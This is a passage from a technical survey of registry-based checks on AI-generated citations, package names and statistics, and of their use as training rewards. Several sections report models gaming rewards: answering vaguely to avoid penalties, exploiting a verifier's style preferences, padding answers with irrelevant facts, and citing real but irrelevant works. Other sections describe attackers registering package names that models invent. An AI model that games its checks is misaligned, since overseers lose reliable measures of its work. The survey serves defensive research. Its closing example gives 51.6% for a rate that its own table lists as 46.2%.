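With *L* = 1, the model gains by answering if its reference is more likely than not to be real. With *L* = 9, it needs a 90% chance. With no penalty, it gains by guessing even when the reference is very unlikely to be real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper in which Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training and testing have this flaw, because they reward confident guessing over abstention. The model doesn't have to calculate *p* for these incentives to work, because training makes it more likely to answer the kinds of request where answering has been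 rewarded, and less likely to answer others.

Errors by the checker move the threshold. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share *a* of real references and wrongly accepts a share *b* of fabricated ones. A reference then passes with probability *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, and answering pays if this is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). Solving for *p* gives the new threshold, which holds as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1:

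*p* > (*L* − *b*(1 + *L*)) ÷ ((1 + *L*)(1 − *a* − *b*))

| Checker | Threshold at *L* = 1 | Threshold at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50% | 90% |
| Rejects 10% of real references | 56% | 100% |
| Accepts 10% of fabricated references | 44% | 89% |
| Both | 50% | 100% |

At *L* = 1, wrong rejections train the model to decline some requests when its reference would probably be real, and wrong acceptances train it to give references that are probably fabricated. If both error rates are 10%, their effects on the threshold cancel out, but the average difference in reward between a real and a fabricated reference shrinks from 2 to 1.6, which weakens the training signal. Heavy penalties make wrong rejections much more harmful. At *L* = 9, if the checker rejects 10% of real references, the model gains nothing on average by citing a work it is certain about.

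Some of the open checkers compared earlier would make poor rewards. Hallucinator's false-flag rate of 39% and recall of 88% would put the threshold at 78% when *L* = 1, and with any penalty above about 1.6 the model would maximize its reward by never citing anything. One advantage of a reward over a journal's screening is that the threshold doesn't depend on prevalence. A false-flag rate of 1% would swamp an editor with false accusations but would barely move the threshold at *L* = 1.

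### Experiments with factuality rewards

In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite learned from human ratings to support its answers with quotations from web pages. Later projects replaced the raters with programs that checked each claim. These programs ranked pairs of answers the model had already written, and the model then trained on those pairs. More recent experiments score new answers that the model writes during training.

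Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the reward from the formula with *L* = 1, and a language model decided whether each answer was correct. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions with search results supplied. Its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns *c* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *c*) ÷ 2, so their results can be set against the theory:

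| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as they should. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0, which gives the highest score when wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. But that score weighs the outcomes exactly as the recommended reward does. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model in the last row would score higher, by about 52 to 49. The right setting depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

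In the same experiments, wrong rejections may have taught a model to abstain. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. Rules often reject correct answers in unexpected wording, and at *L* = 1 abstaining earns more reward on average than answering once the verifier rejects more than half of the correct answers. Wei and colleagues didn't measure the verifier's error rate, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

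*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also gets 1. With this reward alone, answering could never score higher than abstaining. A second part of the training objective, the KL penalty, prevents constant abstention by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The model can then increase its reward with the least drift by keeping the answers that are usually right and abstaining on the others.

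This worked well for Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On one set of short questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% and was right on 40.2% of those it answered, up from 22.3%. Its average score on ten tests of general ability hardly changed.

This reward would work poorly for references, though. Web pages about a subject seldom contradict an invented reference, so most fabrications would probably pass. In a registry check, a missing record is at least evidence against the reference.

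Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded long answers for the share of their claims that a web search supported. Checking an answer took about two minutes at first, and they had to cut this to under five seconds to use it in training. With a further reward for relevance, the share of supported claims in Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward for each sentence of the model's reasoning that the evidence supports, which gives the model some feedback even when few of its final answers are right.

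### The closest experiments to a registry reward

No published experiment seems to train a model with a reward based on looking up its freely written references in an open registry such as Crossref. The closest is *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo et al., 2026), which trains one model to write peer reviews and another to write authors' replies. The models search an index of 593,092 computer-science papers from arXiv. Every reference must match the title and arXiv number of a paper in their search log, and a single failure takes one point off the whole text's score.

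On reviews, the average score for traceable references rose from −0.82 to 0.86, where the lowest possible score is −1. Su and colleagues used the same rule for training and testing, so the gain mainly shows that the model learned to follow the rule. GPT-5.2 scored −0.46 with the same search tool. The rule also counts a real paper as a hallucination if the model cites it from memory, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 invented most of its references.

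The all-or-nothing penalty is reasonable here because comparing a reference with a search log should produce few errors. The penalty would be harsher with an ordinary registry check. A checker that wrongly rejected 2% of real references would fail about one in ten lists of five real references and about a third of lists of 20.

Su and colleagues built their own index because the limits on outside search services would have stalled training. Another recent training run produced 58,368 attempts to answer questions. If each attempt had three references, checking them all would require about 175,000 searches, which would take nearly half a year at OpenAlex's free allowance of 1,000 a day. Anyone who trains a model on registry checks will need a local copy of the registry.

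*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses registry identifiers in a different task. A model reads a passage with its citation removed, searches Semantic Scholar and selects a paper. The reward is 1 if the paper's identifier, or its title as a fallback, matches that of the work the author cited, and 0 otherwise. After training on only 350 passages, a four-billion-parameter model chose the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%.

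The model can select only papers it has found, so it can't invent one. But declining to choose earns no more reward than a wrong choice, so guessing is always the better strategy. Sound alternatives to the author's choice also earn no reward. *CiteGuard* (2025) describes a passage on behavioural cloning, or learning by imitation, that cites a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle. The program suggested a 2001 paper called "A Framework for Behavioural Cloning", and human annotators judged both relevant. ATTRICITE's training would have given no reward for the 2001 paper.

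Some rewards depend only on whether a citation points to something the model was given. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), the heaviest penalty is for a citation number that matches no passage, such as a 7 when the model received only five passages. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for the share of cited identifiers that exist in a store of retrieved text. A language model separately judges whether the text supports the claim.

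### Do existing rewards encourage fabrication?

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward while doing worse at what the reward is meant to measure. Naboulsi tested whether fabricated references are already an example. He put 900 questions to 12 versions of three open models, taken from different stages of post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking post-trained versions for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34% to 74%.

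A scoring program that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the post-trained version's answer above the untrained version's 86% of the time. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. However, most of the increase in fabrication had already occurred by the end of the first stage, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

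Naboulsi's study also shows the risk of using raw lookups as a reward. The lookups matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, and they accepted many fabricated references. The 74% figure was 57% before he had a language model re-examine the doubtful acceptances.

### Earning the reward without citing well

The simplest way for a model to avoid penalties is to make fewer claims that a program can check. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to 0.001 in one test, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. A weight of 0.001 worked for the larger of their two models, so developers have to find the right weight by experiment. The larger model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect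 claims.

Other designs reward completeness directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for truthfulness with one for covering a checklist of facts. In the *DR Tulu* reward, a claim that needs a citation but has none loses credit.

Paying for more claims can produce irrelevant ones, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they compared versions of their reward:

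| What the reward measured | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores but the least helpful answers. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was, and it said he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. To measure relevance, the researchers had a language model compare each answer with the original model's answer to the same question.

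A registry reward is especially open to this problem, because any real work passes, however irrelevant. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for search agents by replacing a citation in a finished answer with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. In up to 6.7% of cases, the altered answer scored at least as well as the original. A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages eliminated every such case among 593 questions. With a larger set of penalties, the altered answer still scored at least as well in 3.4% of cases, because the replacement sometimes removed a penalty that the original answer had incurred.

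Liu and colleagues then trained a model with the stronger penalty. Citation precision rose by two percentage points, but on one of three question sets they couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points in correct answers. Only 18 of the 58,368 training attempts cited a real but unretrieved passage, so the penalty could rarely affect training.

A model that must retrieve papers before citing them can still cite an irrelevant one. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) includes a bonus for well-cited reasoning only if the final answer is correct. This gives the model less reason to add citations for their own sake, but it works only for questions with a known answer.

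A model could also learn to cite only famous works, although this is a prediction from the formula rather than a measured result. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of well-known papers and 40% of old regional reports, and never accepts a fabrication. At *L* = 1, the threshold is 51% for the papers and 83% for the reports. Naser found that models recall foundational works more accurately than recent ones, so *p* is already higher for famous papers. Training data could add to the bias. For example, Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited work appeared near the top of a Semantic Scholar search.

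Giving "not found" a reward of 0 would protect citations of obscure works, but it would also leave invented, untraceable papers unpenalised. Because an occasional false match would earn a reward of 1, the model would do better on average by guessing than by abstaining. A better compromise may be to penalise a missing record only if the registry ought to contain the work, and to treat other missing records as abstentions. Citing an obscure report would then neither raise nor lower the model's reward.

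Finally, a model can learn how much error the checker tolerates. A title-only check would reward the Copilot entry despite its three wrong authors. A rule that accepts an author list when 60% of the names match would pass a five-author reference with two invented names. Training reinforces whatever passes, so *b* can rise well above the rate testers measured on ordinary fabrications. If *b* reaches 50%, guessing is always worthwhile at *L* = 1.

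Other factuality rewards have had similar problems. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced their yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain writing styles higher. The yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer was harder to exploit.

It also helps to test the trained model with a checker that wasn't used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a different version of their claim checker and a stronger judge of relevance for the final evaluation. For references, a developer could train with one registry, then test with another and compare full author lists. People should also inspect a sample of the references that the training checker accepted, because it won't flag the kinds of fabrication that the model has learned to get past it.

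## Court cases, software packages and statistics

Lawyers, programmers and economists also name things that somebody keeps a list of, so a program should be able to check their claims much as it checks references. How well this works depends mainly on the registry:

| Domain | How complete the registry is | Who may add records | Identifiers | Is the content behind the record open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
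| Scholarly works | Good for recent articles, patchy for old works and reports | Mostly publishers; some repositories accept uploads from anyone | DOI, for most recent works | Often behind a paywall |
| US court cases | The main free database lacks about one citation in ten | The database's staff, who copy what courts decide | Volume and page; one case can have several | Public domain, but often without official page numbers |
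| Software packages | Complete, because the standard installer fetches only what the index lists | Anyone with an email address | The exact name | Yes |
| Official statistics | Good for what an agency publishes, thin for many countries | Statistical agencies | Series, place and date, but values change with revisions | The tables are; the survey answers behind them usually aren't |

### Court cases

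A US case citation contains its own identifier. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, a printed collection of court decisions. Page 767 supports the lawyer's statement, and the brackets give the court and year. A program can look up the volume and first page, then check that the case name matches.

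Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used such lookups in *Who Checks the Citations?* to measure how often eight models fabricated citations. ChatGPT offered these models to free users between late 2023 and late 2025. They asked each model to draft the same 92 legal documents, modelled on real filings that contained fabricated cases, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free non-profit database, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the volume and page led to a case with another name. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the volume and page of Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

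The share of citations that were hallucinated fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to be due to chance. It isn't explained by newer models tending to cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of fabrications per document has grown faster than the rate. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on its successors.

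### Five kinds of legal error

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used language models, and altered citations in half of them. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a real case decided, and the researchers checked these statements by hand in Westlaw. The set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

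The researchers gave GPT-5 search tools and up to 30 steps per text. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8.

| Error | How the researchers made it | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Invented a reporter, volume and page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | Swapped in another real case's name or numbers | 100% | 83.8% |
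| Wrong page | Moved the supporting page to an earlier one in the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | Changed what the court decided, or used a model's wrong account of it | 83.2% | 66.4% |

A database lookup can reveal the first two errors, and GPT-5 caught them all, but its result for non-existent cases is probably too favourable. The percentages imply that the test portion had only about 31 such cases, and every one cited a reporter that doesn't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model that makes up a case normally cites a real reporter, and the invented numbers may lead to a different case.

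Detecting the other three errors requires the text of the decision, and detecting wrong pages also requires the official page numbers. These come from commercial publishers' editions, so free databases often lack them. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Results for pages were even worse in an earlier set, reported in Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, where GPT-5 caught 18.2% of wrong pages and 97.1% of name mismatches. When page numbers were missing, GPT-5 sometimes found a web page that quoted the decision with them.

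*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a later benchmark, focuses on the content of court decisions. A checker must classify each of its 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found in the decision.

### False flags in legal checking

GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. The test portion had roughly 1,000 sound citations, so these figures imply about 385 false flags for GPT-5 and about 60 for Claude Code. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, so even at Claude Code's rate, a law clerk checking it would have to look into about 60 false flags.

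Some of the false flags come from gaps in the registry. The original briefs contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener couldn't find 2,854 of them. Most of the missing ones use a number assigned by Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, which a free database may not recognise even if it holds the case. The test portion had 132 such citations, all genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code flagged only 14 citations because it searched for the case by its content. That method can confirm that the case exists, but it doesn't check the citation number.

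GPT-5 verified 40 of the 132 through other sources. It accepted one, "Walters v. Benedict College, 2006 WL 644442", partly because a federal court document quoted the citation. This evidence has the same weakness as a citation-only record in Google Scholar. Liu and colleagues know of more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and judges repeat the invented names when they reprimand the people responsible. A search for "Graham v. Nyquist", which doesn't exist, can therefore lead to a genuine court order. A checker should accept only the decision itself or its docket entry (the court's own log of the case).

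The searches are also slow. The median excerpt had two citations, but GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt and ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts. Still, the agents found more than ten mistakes made by lawyers rather than AI. One brief cited page 659 of volume 216 when the case is in volume 276.

### Software packages

Programmers build on packages of reusable code that other people have published. Python programmers get most of theirs from an index called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. When a language model writes code, it often names packages to install, and it invents some of the names.

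The largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. It collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, then compared them with complete lists from PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 different names among them. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

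In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions, about the same as those of the best commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, no longer did worse than the others.

Invented package names recur far more often than invented references. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten repetitions. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. A blacklist would therefore catch more invented packages than invented references, but an attacker can also predict which names to register.

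### Why existence proves little

An attacker asks popular models for code, notes which non-existent packages they keep recommending, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. Developers who follow the recommendation then install the malicious code. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a package's first upload.

A lookup catches an invented package name only while the mistake is fairly harmless, when nobody has registered the name and the installation would fail with an error anyway. Once an attacker has registered it, the lookup reports a match. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) calls this the illusion of verification and warns that attackers can also create convincing documentation and a fake project page, which may deceive even a careful developer.

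So far, people seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers out may have registered some of the others. But the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

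Restricted decoding, which *PackMonitor* (2026) applies to package names, doesn't solve the problem either, because it still allows a name that an attacker has registered. Rewarding a model in training for naming registered packages would also teach it to recommend the attacker's package, though this would seldom happen at the registration rate Churilov found.

### What else a package checker can use

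A package's record has other details that help to distinguish an established project from a trap:

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A package first uploaded after the model wrote its name can't be the one the model meant | Some malicious packages are older than the model |
| Publisher | Only the Ember project can publish npm packages whose names begin with "@ember/" | Most names have no such protection |
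| Downloads | Many people have used the package, so someone has probably noticed any malware | New packages have few downloads, and victims of an invented name add to its count |
| Name | It is one letter away from a well-known package | Many honest packages have similar names |

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combines signals of this kind. Its program first checks whether a package exists on PyPI, then uses a classifier to examine ten features of the package's name and record. Half of the hallucinations it flagged were registered packages, mostly low-quality lookalikes, such as "pil" and "faiss", of well-known projects. An existence check alone would have accepted them all. Even with the program in place, only 76% of runs on 300 prompts produced code free of hallucinated packages.

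Fuzzy matching is dangerous for package names because an installer fetches the package with the exact name it receives. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, and 81 are within two edits. A bibliographic checker might treat these as typos and report a match, so a package checker has to compare names exactly, ignoring only the differences that the index ignores.

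Package checkers also produce false positives. Churilov's earlier versions used name lists from 2025 and treated the names in import statements as package names, although "import PIL", for example, normally loads a package called Pillow. Churilov corrected these errors by querying the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart, with two methods, and the measured rates of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Python's built-in modules cause a similar problem because they aren't on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that counting these modules as invented raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Retrieving package information for the models before they answered cut the true rate to 11.5%.

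### Tying a number to its source

A statistic such as "5.7%" has no title or author to compare and could come from thousands of tables. A program can check it only if the text also identifies the dataset, series, place, date and unit.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Google models trained to write a short question next to each statistic they generate, such as what share of the world's energy was renewable in 2021. A program turns the question into a database query and shows the official value beside the model's number. The values come from Data Commons, a Google collection of more than 250 billion data points from statistical agencies and other public bodies. It has over 180,000 national statistics for the United States but far fewer for most other countries. The reader can see when the two numbers disagree, but the official value may come from the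 wrong series if the program mistranslated the question.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a stricter procedure:

1. A program retrieves the relevant values from a database and gives each one an identifier.
2. The model writes its answer and attaches an identifier to every number it takes from the data.
3. A second program looks up each identifier and compares the number in the text with the stored value.
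4. The software that displays the answer marks the numbers that agree and warns about those that don't. Numbers without an identifier get no mark.

The model can't fake the mark, because the display software adds it only after the comparison. The data provider or the application's developer chooses how close the numbers must be:

- **Exact:** the numbers are equal.
- **Rounded:** they are equal after the program rounds both to a set number of decimals.
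- **Alias:** they are equal after a change of scale, such as from thousands to units.
- **Tolerance:** they differ by no more than a set amount, and the text includes a word such as "about".

### When a true number fails

Philippine economic growth in 2024 shows how a program can reject true statements. Each statement below is correct, but its number differs from the one in the record:

| Statement | Value in the record | Reason for the difference |
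|---|---|---|
| The economy grew by 5.69% in 2024 | 5.69201612823412% | Rounding |
| The first official estimate of growth was 5.6% | 5.7% | Revision |
| The economy's output was 26.4 trillion pesos | 26,446,369 | The record is in millions |

The first case is Solatorio's own demonstration. The World Bank's database returned the long number, the model sensibly shortened it, and the exact rule produced a warning. The rounded rule would accept the shortened number. But it rounds both numbers, so a program set to whole percentages would also accept a false claim of 6.4%, since 6.4 and 5.69 both round to 6. It is safer to round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the text gives. Claims of 5.69%, 5.7% and 6% then pass, but 6.4% fails because the stored value rounds to 5.7.

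In the second case, the number changed after publication. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2025) announced growth of 5.6% on 30 January and raised the figure to 5.7% on 3 April, as Flores (2025) reported in *Philippines revises Q4 2024 GDP up to 5.3% y/y*. A news article from February or a history of the estimates can give 5.6% without being wrong. The checker therefore needs the release date as well as the year the figure describes. It also needs access to old releases, because a registry that stores only the latest value can't confirm an earlier one.

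The third value comes from the Department of Budget and Management's *Macroeconomic Parameters, 2024-2028*. Converting 26.4 trillion pesos to millions gives 26,400,000, which is 46,369 less than the record. The alias rule requires the values to be equal after the change of scale, so it rejects the statement. To accept it, the program would have to convert the record to trillions, which gives 26.446369, and then round to one decimal. Solatorio's rules are applied separately, so none of them combines these two steps. Only the tolerance rule could accept the statement, and only if the statement includes "about".

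### Choosing the wrong number

A number can also pass the check when the sentence around it is false, because the program in Solatorio's procedure compares only the value. If a model writes that Indonesia grew by 5.7% and attaches the identifier for the Philippines, the number still passes. As with references, the model should state the place, series and date separately so that the program can compare them with the record. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model made a similar mistake when it described growth in 2024 as "projected", although the database had supplied it as an ordinary annual figure.

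Solatorio proves that the program never marks a number that fails the chosen rule, but doesn't measure how often models attach identifiers, or attach the right ones. *DataSTORM* (2026) offers some evidence from a similar system, which writes reports from databases and cites the query behind each number. When an author inspected 50 numbers, 43 matched the cited result, five didn't and two were unclear. The query was right for 47 and unclear for the other three. A simple comparison program could have caught the five mismatches, but a person had to judge whether each query answered the question.

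Claims that require calculation are harder to check. *ClaimDB* (2026) tests whether models can verify claims against 80 databases, averaging 11 tables and 4.5 million records each. More than half of the 30 models had an accuracy below 55%. A program can recompute a ratio or a total once someone has specified the formula, but the model first has to choose the right columns and decide how to handle missing values. In *VADE* (2026), a system that generates test questions from official sources, a reviewer must check whether an undefined threshold, rounding rule, treatment of missing data or choice of revision leaves a question without a single correct answer.

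### When the method transfers

The value of a failed lookup depends on how complete the registry is, while the value of a successful one depends on who could have created the record. For US court cases, a successful lookup is strong evidence that the case exists, but a failed one in a free database is weak evidence that it doesn't. For software packages, a failed lookup is strong evidence and a successful one is weak. Checking a statistic also requires comparing the claimed figure with the right version of the record, in the right unit.

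The bibliographic method therefore carries over to another domain under these conditions:

- The text names one particular thing, in a form that leads to one record.
- The registry is meant to include everything of that kind, or the checker knows what it leaves out.
- Nobody can easily add a record to match what a model has invented. Otherwise, the checker must at least reject records that are newer than the model's answer.
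- The text gives details besides the identifier, so that a wrong identifier causes a conflict.
- The registry keeps old versions if its records change.
- The program can read the content behind the record if it has to check a quotation or page number.

Institutions can create some of these conditions where they are missing. Many companies keep their own lists of approved packages, which outsiders can't add to, although these lists are only as reliable as the companies' malware checks. In Canada, the non-profit database CanLII gives free public access to judgments from all the country's courts, with generally complete coverage since about 2001. One Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search there, but CanLII doesn't currently allow automated agents to do that search.

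## What a lookup cannot check, and how far oversight can scale

A registry lookup would report a match when a model gets every detail of a real paper's reference right, even if the model misdescribes the paper's contents. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly referenced the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time.

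### Sound references with unsupported claims

The HalluHard benchmark measures how often this happens in conversation. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

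In the first three domains, a program built around GPT-5-mini judges up to five claims from each answer:

1. It searches the web for the cited source, up to five times, and fetches full texts, including PDFs.
2. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
3. It decides whether the reference leads to a real source whose details match.
4. It decides whether that source fully supports the claim.

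A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. Even a real court case with the wrong year fails the first, and a claim the source only partly supports fails the second.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. Invented functions were more common than invented packages. A lookup in the package index would miss, for example, a call to "read_jsonl" in pandas, because pandas is a real Python package even though it has no function by that name.

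These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 ran in its "thinking" mode.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
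| Programming (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

The two small increases could be due to chance. Developers have since replaced all the tested models, so the levels are out of date. The more useful result is how search changed the kind of error. Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions, and subtracting the failed references from all the failures gives the middle column below:

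| Model | Reference failed | Reference sound, claim unsupported | Either | References' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% | 12% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% | 24% |

With search, GPT-5.2 made far fewer reference errors, but it cited sound references that didn't support its claims almost as often as it did without search. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on both. Fan and colleagues think the difference is partly because Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. If so, GPT-5.2 was often citing papers it had not read in full.

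To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled over 120 claims by hand. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content verdicts. An error rate of up to 12% on content is large compared with Opus 4.5's 22.6%, but too small to account for GPT-5.2's 46.2%. Some of the judge's errors may come from the 1,500-word limit, which can cut out the supporting passage.

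Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. A program that looks up the references after each answer and removes the incorrect ones before the model uses them again can prevent these repeated errors.

### Searching the source for a quotation

The most mechanical test of support is to have the model quote the words it relies on, then search the source for them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 models, including several from 2026. They gave each model 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four medical guidelines, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the cited section, and a language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim.

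| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported somewhere in the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

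Most of the larger models could quote accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. For instance, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week.

The last column shows that this is often a fault in the quoting rather than the claim. When the judge searched the rest of what the model had read, it found the missing evidence for most of Opus 5's partly supported claims. There were only two outright contradictions in about 7,000 claims. Most models scored higher when told that the quotations had to support every point, though a gap remained. The conditions were favourable, because the guidelines answered every question and the models had the text to work from.

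A quotation search can reject a sound quotation because of formatting. Only 44.8% of Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline character for character, but another 23.9% matched once the program ignored capital letters and small differences in symbols. The search can also accept a misleading fragment. A model could defend its claim about SimpleQA by quoting the words "change over time", which appear in the paper just after "should not". Requiring whole sentences would prevent this particular error, but a mechanical search still couldn't check whether the quoted words support the claim, because that depends on what they mean.

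### Comparing values

For numbers, a program can also check what each one measures. Suppose a model writes that with web search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's research claims had unsupported content. A search of the paper for "6.4" would find the number in the table, but it is the rate for failed references. A program that had the table as structured data could look up the model, the setting and the type of failure, and would find that the correct rate is 51.6%.

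This check is purely mechanical if the publisher supplies the data in that form, as statistical agencies do. Most papers only print their tables, so a language model has to extract the values first, and it may get them wrong. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy.

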